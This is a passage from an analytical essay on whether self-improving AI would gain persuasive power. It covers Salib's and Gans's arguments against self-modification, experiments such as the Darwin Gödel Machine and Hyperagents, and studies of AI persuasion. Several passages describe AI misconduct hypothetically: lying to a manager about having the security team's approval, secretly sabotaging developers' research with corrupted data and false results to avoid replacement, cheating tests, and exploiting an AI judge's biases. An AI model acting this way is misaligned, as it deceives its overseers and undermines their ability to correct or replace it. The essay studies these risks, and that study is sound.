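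The condition also allows much weaker connections. Suppose social skill starts at 1 and gains one point whenever programming ability increases tenfold. It rises without limit, so it satisfies the second premise, but it takes about 2,400 generations to reach 100. If social skill instead levels off, perhaps because people can be persuaded of only so much, the premise is false for any level above that limit.

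This version, which MIRI finds more plausible than Bostrom's, answers Davis's complaint about the single dimension, but it still depends on continued growth. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of what he calls structural obstacles. If a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain, then a 2.5 per cent gain, and so on, the system would never get more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both give too little support for their assumptions about growth.

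### Does skill at building AI go with skill at persuading people?

Even if growth continues, persuasion improves only if the second premise holds for it. Chalmers calls the extent of correlations between capacities "a substantive open question". He says programming ability could explode while the ability to solve social problems does not, and he warns that correlations found in humans may not hold in machines. He still suspects that enough capacities are correlated to make the explosion interesting.

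MIRI's reply to Davis asks whether a cascade of improvements in programming would also improve abilities such as an AI's "psychology modules" or leave them far behind, but it gives no evidence specific to psychology. It does say we should expect a general AI to specialise, preferring electrical engineering to impressionist painting because engineering helps with more goals. By that reasoning, an AI would make persuasion a high priority, but it would then be building the skill deliberately. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, also predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills.

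Chalmers makes the second premise easier to satisfy in two ways. First, the correlation needs to hold only within some type of system, which designers could then keep building. Second, it is enough for G to be correlated with the ability to *create* systems that have H, even if G isn't correlated with H itself. The company's programmer could remain bad at writing letters and build a second system to write them, just as human engineers can build a charming chatbot without being charming themselves.

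This is probably the best reply to the objection that intelligence is many abilities, because one skill can be useful for building the others. But the builder still has to know when it has succeeded. MIRI points out that it is much easier to tell whether an algorithm is making progress on visual puzzles than on ethical questions. Persuasion is somewhere in between, because it is easy to check whether the manager signed, but each test requires a manager to persuade.

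Believers can also point to evidence that human mental abilities are correlated. According to the book *Hive Mind*, someone who does well on a vocabulary test is probably also better than average at memorising numbers and solving wood-block puzzles. Gottfredson (2011), in *Intelligence*, recounts how the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued for seven primary abilities against Charles Spearman's single general factor, *g*, but eventually conceded that *g* contributed to all seven. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* attributes some of the correlation to causes that affect many skills at once, such as childhood nutrition and lead exposure.

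None of the tests just mentioned requires anyone to change another person's mind. More importantly, a correlation between people doesn't show that improving one skill improves another. Hanson notes that a general factor would appear even if every module varied independently, because different tasks share modules. If programming and letter-writing each used ten equally important modules and shared five of them, people's scores on the two tasks would have a correlation of 0.5. But a system that improved only the five modules specific to programming would get no better at writing letters.

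It therefore matters what the system improves. A better general learning method might help with everything, while a better tool for searching code might help only with code. A commenter on Overcoming Bias considers this a crux of the disagreement with Hanson. If intelligence has a simple core, such as a learning algorithm that works in many domains, an improvement to the core would help in all of them. If learning consists of hundreds of specific kinds, the commenter would basically accept Hanson's view. Language models offer some support to both sides. The same training procedure can produce a model that writes code or one that writes letters, but which one it produces depends a good deal on the data.

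### Understanding morality without following it

Davis argues that an AI would need a good understanding of what people consider moral to be a master manipulator, because one that came across as completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage. He sees some truth in the idea, central to *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand people's moral standards is a strategic weakness. He takes some reassurance from this, because he finds it hard to see what technical difficulty there would be in getting an AI that understands human morality to follow it.

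He suggests giving the AI a list of admirable people and telling it not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people must be dead, because Bostrom would predict that the AI will manipulate the preferences of living people.

MIRI replies that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Con artists, for example, use such understanding to deceive people. If the programmer learns that the manager would never approve a change made behind the security team's back, it can use that knowledge to seek his approval honestly, by consulting the team, or dishonestly, by falsely telling him that it already has.

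Davis claims only that developers could easily make an AI that understood morality follow it, not that it would do so automatically. MIRI replies that until a capable AI exists, programmers have to rely on their own fallible attempts to define someone's preferences in code. Once it exists, they can ask it to work out what admirable people who have died would have wanted, but they must already be able to trust its answer. Language models have made it easier to specify preferences, because they learn from text what the relevant words mean. Trusting the AI's answer remains difficult, because an AI that is very good at manipulation may convince developers that it is following their rule whether or not it is.

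## The objection that an AI would not want to rewrite itself

An AI that builds a better AI has to trust what it has built, just as its own developers have to trust it. Salib thinks this gives most AIs that could improve themselves a good reason not to do so. He applies the standard argument for fearing superintelligence to the AI itself. If a much more capable system with different goals would be dangerous to people, it would also be dangerous to the weaker AI that made it.

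The objection is to the second step of the chain, that the AI would choose to improve itself. Believers say it would, because being more capable helps with almost any goal. Salib answers that greater capability helps only with the goals of the improved system, which may differ from those of the system that made the improvements.

### Why an AI might fear its successor

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. The new system starts taking apart the hardware the paper-clip AI runs on, and destroys that AI when it resists.

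Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the paper-clip AI earns credit only for paper clips it makes itself, and it copies that rule into its successor, the successor will earn credit only for the paper clips it makes. The two will then compete for steel, and the successor will be better at getting it.

The AI could instead tie both systems to one shared score, or retrain its own weights so that there is never a second system. But training doesn't reliably make a system pursue the score. The system may instead learn to pursue something that accompanied the reward during training, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. In an experiment Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though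 half were useless.

A paper-clip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal into the right shape. If it retrains itself, the new version may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The new version is better as measured by the score, but the old version would regard it as a failure. The AI can easily copy its score, but its real goals are somewhere in billions of weights that it can't interpret. Salib concludes that aligning an improved AI, or making it pursue the goals its maker intends, is roughly as hard for an AI as for people.

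The company's programmer would face the same problem. If it cares about writing good software and retrains itself on how many tests its code passes, it may turn into a system that cares about passing tests, which it can sometimes do by cheating.

### Which ability comes first

Salib thinks that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. He considers all six possible orders.

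| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
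| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He expects AIs to gain easier abilities before harder ones, and he thinks seeing the risk is the easiest. An AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do machine learning research beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still, because only a few of the many ways to build a capable system produce an aligned one.

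People fit this ranking. Most can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI research, and none has solved alignment. Salib thought the language model GPT-4 fit it too, because it could explain why one AI might threaten another but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research.

He also argues that the dangerous orders would be likely only in a world that was safer for other reasons. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier than that, they would probably solve it soon. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that solved alignment first would use the solution to preserve its own goals, and people who knew how to align an AI might still fail to do it under commercial pressure.

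The ranking also assumes that self-improvement requires advanced research skill. Salib himself gave a reason to doubt this in *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (2024), a podcast by Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja. He said that models such as GPT-4 might help produce their successors just by writing their training text, and that there could be ways of self-improving that don't require an elite computer scientist. A system might then improve itself a good deal before it understood that it had goals it could lose.

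Salib sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals. He calls them a serious danger but doesn't count what they do as self-improvement, because the classic argument is about rational actors. That is a fair reply to the classic argument, but it leaves out one way AI could improve AI.

### An economist's version

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle" economy, where the strong can take everything from the weak. People have strengths between 0 and 1, and a paper-clip AI starts at 0. The AI can raise its strength to *y* at a cost of *c(y)*, so the resources it has left for paper clips are:

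everything owned by people weaker than *y* − *c(y)*

Suppose, in an invented example, that people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, and that an AI uses up 40*y*² units to reach strength *y*. It can then take 100*y* units from the people weaker than it, which leaves it with 100*y* − 40*y*². That amount rises until *y* reaches 1, so the AI takes all 100 units and keeps 60. If reaching strength *y* uses up 100*y*² units instead, the AI does best at *y* = 0.5, where it takes 50 units, keeps 25 and leaves the stronger half of the population alone. An AI that starts with nothing also needs a way to get its first resources without spending any, and Gans notes that philosophers usually suggest persuading people or trading with them.

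Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paper-clip AI and would take its resources, leaving it unable to make paper clips. The paper-clip AI therefore never switches on a power-seeking specialist. It does switch on research AIs, because they have no power to take anything from it and have the same reason as it does not to switch on a power-seeker.

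If skill at influencing people counts as power, the model contradicts the old argument, because it implies that the company's programmer would build itself better research assistants but not a master persuader.

The argument depends heavily on the first assumption, which Salib calls contestable. Gans says that the danger returns if a single AI can change itself and still commit itself to its original goals, and that his paper can't settle whether it could. Agents that edit their own scaffolds already improve without switching on a separate agent, so they don't fit the assumption well. Gans introduced the argument in Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), which called it preliminary, and the journal *AI & Society* published his paper in 2026.

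### Improvements that leave the goals alone

The most obvious reply to Salib is that an AI could become more capable without changing its goals, for example by running on faster chips or running many copies of itself.

Salib thinks copies could become rivals, because a system that has learned to maximise the metal *it* bends will produce copies that each try to maximise the metal they bend themselves. Large groups, such as companies and governments, also behave in ways that none of their members intended. He accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but says the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people could notice. A mind running very fast might also develop new priorities, since everything around it would seem slow.

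These answers show that such improvements carry some risk, but not that the risk would deter an AI. It could delete each copy after a task, before the copy had much chance to compete with it. It could also rent chips from somebody else's data centre. A better scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, along with whatever goals they contain. Salib himself says that his problem arises most clearly when an AI trains a new model or retrains itself. His argument is therefore weakest for the mildest forms of self-modification, which also least resemble the old argument's leap to superintelligence.

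### Whether an AI could align its own successor

An AI might also find alignment easier than people do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that early AIs would face a problem quite similar to ours. They might first build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust, and could do far more alignment research in a few months than people have done so far. If people had aligned the first AI, it could try the same method on the next one.

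An AI could also change itself in small steps, testing each change on a copy first to see whether it altered the copy's decisions in the wrong way. But such a test detects only the differences the tester thinks to look for, and a copy clever enough to recognise the test might behave well until it was over. No one knows whether an AI would be better than people at catching such a copy.

Even if an AI couldn't be sure that an improved version would keep its goals, it might take the risk. Suppose it can achieve 10 units of whatever it wants as it is, and an improved version would achieve 100 units if it kept the same goals and none if it didn't. An AI that maximises its expected result should improve itself whenever the chance of keeping its goals is above 10 per cent, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. If its developers plan to replace it next month, it may expect to achieve only 1 unit by holding back,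 and a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. A more cautious AI would require better odds. So the difficulty of alignment doesn't settle whether an AI would rewrite itself, which also depends on how much it expects to gain and what will happen to it otherwise.

### A system that does not mind being replaced

Salib's argument is mainly about goals. This weakens the reply that people fear a superintelligence partly because they want to stay alive, while an AI may have no such wish. Salib says in a footnote that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a more powerful system that was perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. But an AI that didn't mind being deleted would still have a reason not to rewrite itself if it cared about paper clips and expected its successor to care about something else.

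Salib's argument is much weaker for a system without lasting goals. If the company asks its AI programmer to speed up a training program for next year's model, the programmer may care only about finishing that task and have no long-term project that the new model could ruin. Salib's argument therefore depends on the AI pursuing its goals consistently over time, but so does the old argument's claim that an AI would improve itself to serve those goals.

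Selection could matter as well. If ninety-nine AIs hold back and one goes ahead, the next generation comes from the one that went ahead.

### Would adding persuasive skill be as risky as a redesign?

Whether adding only persuasion would be safer than redesigning the whole system depends on how the system adds the skill. This is an inference, since Salib doesn't compare adding one skill with a full redesign.

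If the programmer wrote itself instructions on how to approach the manager, it would change only its scaffold and put its goals at very little risk. Badly worded instructions could still change its behaviour, but it could delete them.

Training its weights on ten thousand negotiations would be riskier. If it rewarded itself for every signature, it might come to value signatures for their own sake, as the AI in the experiment seems to have valued keys, and spend its time collecting approvals nobody needs. It might also learn to ask only for things people already want to give. Training on persuasion could be worse in this respect than training on code, because success is measured by the other person's agreement, which the system can get by giving up what it originally wanted. Still, a short round of extra training would probably change the system less than training a new model from scratch.

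The programmer could also build a separate system to write its letters. A system persuasive enough to win over the manager could also persuade him to give it the programmer's computers, and the programmer, a poor judge of letters, might not foresee this. That danger resembles the one in Gans's model. It mostly disappears if the letter-writer only produces drafts and has no aims of its own.

An AI that accepted Salib's argument would therefore have reason to start by modifying its scaffold. Those changes might be enough to give it the modest skill that Bostrom thinks a system needs to recruit one accomplice. The objection applies more strongly to far superhuman persuasion, if that requires extensive retraining or a new design.

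### Holding back when others do not

An AI that would rather not improve itself might feel forced to because rival AIs were doing so. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than the companies and countries now competing to build them. They might show each other their code, or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do. There might also be very few of them at first, and the first one would have no rivals. He notes that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. Neural networks are hard to understand, and much the same difficulty makes retraining them risky.

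People could still keep building more capable models. Salib suggests that AIs might secretly stop them by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code and producing false results that lead to dead ends. The AIs would have an extra motive, because developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones.

Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. But an AI sabotaging its developers' research would have to deceive the people it worked with, perhaps for years. Not wanting anyone to improve it could therefore give an AI a motive to manipulate people.

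### The predicted plateau

Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs can do all cognitive tasks about as well as an average person, "at least if the AIs have any say". He argues that such an AI would see the risk of improving itself but would not yet have solved alignment, so it would prefer to wait. He was more cautious in the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, saying only that immediate self-improvement "should not be the default". He added that an AI slightly smarter than people might solve alignment faster than they could.

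Current models work on their successors when their developers tell them to, which is evidence against expecting a model to refuse just because it can explain the risk. Alan Rozenshtein, the podcast's host, remarked that Salib's paper would presumably be in GPT-5's training data, so later models may know the argument. But a model can repeat an argument about AI goals without treating it as a reason to act, especially if its training has rewarded it for following instructions.

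The same behaviour is equally poor evidence for the old argument. A model that improves training code because an engineer asked it to has complied with a request, and it might have translated recipes just as readily. To find out whether it wanted to become more capable, researchers would have to give it the means to improve itself, no instruction to do so, and something else worth doing. Salib's prediction is also hard to test while developers make the decisions, because continued progress may show only that the developers want it.

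## What self-modifying systems have achieved

Researchers have already built AI systems that rewrite their own code when told to. The best known became better at programming. A later one also improved at three tasks outside programming, so it is the closest thing so far to a test of whether self-improvement spreads from one skill to another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system changes its own code, then measures whether the new version is better at programming.

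It starts with one simple agent, a language model that has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and the system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
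3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The tolerance in the fourth step was useful. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, and a variant of the system that always built on its latest version did worse.

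In another variant, the first agent made all the edits, however good later agents became. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This comparison is the best evidence that the process was recursive, because it suggests agents that had become better programmers also made better edits.

The underlying model stayed frozen while the agents gave it better tools, such as one that replaces a single line instead of a whole file, and better routines, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. These changes also helped other models. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one.

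The gains carried over less evenly from one test to the other. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, where the starting score was 20.0. Both are programming tests, so even within one broad skill, some improvements helped mainly on the test the agent had evolved on.

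There are also problems with SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which human reviewers were supposed to have removed the unsolvable tasks. OpenAI, which had published the subset, audited it and said in February 2026 that it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

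These flaws make a score of 50 per cent hard to interpret. They matter less when comparing the first agent with the best one, because both used the same model on the same kinds of task, and anything the model had memorised was available to both. But a better scaffold may have helped the model use solutions it had already seen. The rise on Polyglot is useful supporting evidence because Polyglot is less well known and less likely to be in a model's training data.

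### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine practises programming, which happens to be the skill it needs to rewrite itself. Zhang later led a second project on systems without this advantage. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at modifying its own code. The same is presumably true of an agent that gets better at writing to managers.

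The older system also cannot change the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit, which people designed for coding. A hyperagent removes this restriction by combining two agents in one program. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The model stays frozen, and in the main experiments people also fixed the rule for choosing parents and the scoring method.

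Hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on Polyglot, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The other three tasks were outside coding. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and the hyperagents' scores are medians of five runs.

| Task | First agent | Best hyperagent | Existing solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
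| Writing the reward function that trains a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |
| Grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems | 0.0 | 0.610 | 0.670 |

The starting scores of zero make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent failed both tasks because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the early improvement came from learning the format. The existing solutions are a better baseline, and compared with them the results are respectable but not dramatic. For paper review, the 95 per cent confidence interval (0.590 to 0.750) includes the existing solution's score.

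Without any adaptation, the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0.0 on both paper review and robotics. When the researchers rewrote its fixed procedure by hand for each task, it scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robotics. The hyperagents, which made roughly equivalent changes themselves, scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a hyperagent's way of improving would carry over to a new subject. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them the mathematics grading task, which was new to them. At first the hyperagents scored 0.0. The researchers then froze each meta agent, so that it could no longer improve itself, and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents. The best task agents had a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for those produced by the original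 meta agent.

The researchers also transferred each half of the hyperagent separately. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes improvements. It produced a gain of 0.620 on its own, almost as much as the whole hyperagent. The task agent, which had learned to review papers and train robots, produced a median gain of 0.100 on its own, and its results varied widely.

The meta agents had mainly acquired good working habits. They had written code to record the score of every version, and they kept notes on what had worked. In one note, an agent wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that version 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. Such habits would help with almost any task that has a score.

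The advantage shrank when the systems had more time. In a longer, 200-round experiment in which the meta agents could keep improving, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred habits saved time, but there is no good evidence that they raised the level the systems could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

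### How far a better scaffold can go

Later work has made larger gains with the same basic method. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent bases each edit on a single failure, which may have been an accident. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent look for a recurring weakness across several of its own attempts, or compare its attempt at a task with another agent's.

The experiment used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and again changed only the scaffold. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, a gain of six tasks.

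Liu and colleagues also tried the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot on two other programming tests. It raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent on the first and from 41.7 to 55.0 per cent on the second. A scaffold from an earlier method, which had also done well on Polyglot, lowered the score on the first test to 13.3 per cent. A system can thus improve at the tasks it practises and get worse at similar ones. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their method would work for agents that do tasks other than programming.

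In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrite its own scaffold for a set of text-based games. A higher layer of the system could also rewrite the strategy for making those changes. Average progress rose from 42.0 to 81.3 per cent in BabyAI, which tests following instructions, and from 11.6 to 44.6 per cent in Crafter, which requires long-term planning. In the hardest game, the dungeon adventure NetHack, it rose from 0.0 to 0.2 per cent.

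Zhou attributes this pattern to two limits. The frozen model must already be capable of some useful play, because a scaffold can organise the model's abilities but can't add missing ones. The game must also give feedback that lets the system tell good changes from bad ones. In NetHack, the model made so little progress that the system had almost nothing to learn from.

Zhou evolved a separate scaffold for each family of tasks. Some scaffolds did almost perfectly on new puzzles of the same kind, but he reports that what they had learned doesn't automatically carry over to very different games. He also cites a study in which automatic scaffold evolution sometimes did no better than giving an unmodified agent more computing time.

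Both of his limits apply to the programmer that writes bad letters to its manager. The first may not be very severe, because current language models were trained on so much human writing. The second is harder, because no test program can check whether a letter worked.

### The need for a score

Self-improving systems have long depended on outside judgement. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on a human user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules.

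Their survey, published in July 2026, distinguishes two modern substitutes for this user. The first is an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests. The second is a judge, usually another AI model that scores the work against a set of criteria. Judges allow work on tasks with no clear right answer, but a system that optimizes its score hard enough may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of doing the task better. Ren and colleagues conclude that an agent's capability is usually limited by how well its critic resists such exploitation. They also warn that an agent that both proposes and approves its own changes will confirm its own opinions.

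Suppose the programmer wants to write better letters and uses another model to simulate the manager. After a thousand rounds, its letters might be extremely persuasive to that model. But if the model scores letters higher for long lists of evidence, the programmer will add more pages of benchmarks, which may not persuade the real manager. The manager's own reactions would be a much better guide, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

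Unreliable scores are another reason, besides the one that follows from Salib's argument, for a system to change its scaffold before its weights. Ren and colleagues recommend this order while feedback is noisy, because a bad habit in the weights is hard to trace.

The paper-review experiment avoided the problem by using decisions that conferences had already made. These provide an automatic score for a matter of human judgement, and a system could learn something about people from them. But it can't learn from past decisions how someone would react to a letter that nobody has sent.

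Games offer another way around the problem, because the rules determine who wins. The survey describes Richelieu, an agent that plays negotiation-heavy games. It plays against itself, remembers what happened and revises how it negotiates, without necessarily changing its weights. Of all the systems discussed here, it comes closest to improving its own social skill. But it practices against AI players, and the survey notes that winning and losing are not enough to govern persuasion and deception, since a lie that helps the agent win counts as a success.

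### AI in the laboratories' own research

These experiments are small compared with the work that goes into a leading AI model. AI companies now use their models throughout that work, so the models help design their successors. Most figures on how much the models contribute come from the companies themselves.

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the August and February figures, and it has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable.

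The increase in the share of work that Claude leads is striking, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the total time and now took none, the remaining work would still take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be about 35 per cent faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). AI would have to eliminate half of the total time to double the pace in this way.

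The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't measure research progress, though, and researchers could spend much more on AI without making discoveries much faster.

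METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tested their contribution more directly. It used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder, a news site, reports that contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It then gave six AI models the code from March 2026, after 77 earlier records, and let them spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, while METR estimated that human experts would achieve a gain of about 4 per cent for the same money.

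One possible reason is that people had already found most of the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches is very useful in a fresh orchard, but much less useful in one that people have been picking for years. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a deliberately simple agent that had only two tools, so many easy improvements were still available. Its large gains are therefore a poor guide to what the same method could add to a system that experts have already refined.

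### Whether the gains feed on themselves

The old argument requires each improvement to make the next one easier. An AI can help improve AI without meeting that condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight other economists, separates these two ideas. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. By that standard, most technologies have feedback loops, and AI has had them for a long time.

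Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer. It occurs when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. This is a separate question from whether AI does all of the research, because even a fully automated laboratory might slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than its researchers improved.

A laboratory's progress is accelerating in a self-sustaining way if its staff and computers stay the same but successive major improvements take 12 months, then 10, then 8, because each new model is a better researcher. If the improvements take 12, 14 and 17 months instead, the models may still be helping, but the problems are getting harder faster than the models are getting better. If the times fall only because the laboratory buys twice as many computers each year, the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

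Real laboratories most resemble the last case, or are at least hard to distinguish from it, because they keep adding computers while their models improve. Their fast progress is therefore weak evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration. In an informal note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists write that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that they want to know whether to expect this growth to accelerate. The paper derives the conditions under which it would.

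The small experiments control their inputs better, and they don't show acceleration either. Zhou found that the largest improvement usually came in the first round and later gains were smaller. In one of his runs, the best version appeared in the fourth round and the fifth was worse. This is not conclusive, because a score with a maximum must level off eventually, and the last few points are often the hardest to gain. Still, these results are far from the accelerating process Good imagined.

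### From programming to people

The experiments better support the idea that the programmer could deliberately build the missing skill than the idea that its general improvements would carry over to its letters.

Improvements carried over between programming tests, though unevenly. But when the hyperagents moved from papers and robots to mathematics, what they had learned about the old tasks was of little use. They succeeded because they had become better at improving an agent. This resembles Bostrom's idea of indirect reach and fits Chalmers's point that a system can be good at creating an ability it doesn't have itself. Hyperagents shows, on a modest scale, that skill at improvement can be fairly general.

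None of the tasks in Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Mendel Gödel Machine or Zhou's games involved influencing people. The closest was paper review in Hyperagents, where the hyperagents predicted reviewers' decisions. Predicting what a reviewer will decide is part of persuading one, just as the programmer needs to predict what its manager will object to. But no reviewer read anything the hyperagents wrote, so the experiment can't show whether they could have changed a decision.

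There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests whether an agent that improves itself at programming also becomes more persuasive, though one would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take an agent that had improved itself only on programming and have both it and the original agent write messages to volunteers about some public question. Comparing their first messages would show whether any persuasive skill had carried over. Researchers could then let both agents revise their methods after seeing how the volunteers responded, which would show whether the improved agent built the skill faster.

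If the model inside the agent stayed frozen, even a clear success would not show that a system that knows little about people can learn about them by rewriting itself.

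## Whether persuasive skill comes with general ability or needs its own training

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people persuade each other, but they get very little practice persuading anyone. In post-training, the further training that follows, developers usually score a model's answers with automatic tests or with another model that predicts what people will prefer. This can teach a model to predict what people will do or believe without necessarily teaching it how to change their behavior or beliefs.

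To give a model practice, a developer would have to hire many people for it to talk to or find a cheap substitute, such as other AI models playing the listeners. Hiring people is expensive, and the substitutes may not react as people do. If no good substitute exists, even very advanced systems might stay bad at dealing with people. A self-modifying system would have the same difficulty. The programmer, for example, can write ten thousand versions of its letter overnight but has only one manager to test them on.

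Evolution may have made humans better at persuasion than at mathematics, since being persuasive probably helped our ancestors survive and have children, while being good at calculus didn't. Machines may therefore need to improve more to beat us at persuasion than at mathematics.

The argument that persuasion takes practice could fail in two ways. A system with enough general intelligence might need little practice with people. A system might also persuade people by having more relevant facts at hand than they do, without being good at reading people.

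### What makes a model more persuasive

The best evidence comes from the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation of two to ten turns in which the model tried to persuade them. A model's effect, in points, is the average final rating of the people it talked to minus that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

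Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The conversations changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model did. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener.

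| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training computation, identical post-training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the training computation, developers' own post-training | 0.32 (not reliable) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not reliable) |
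| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

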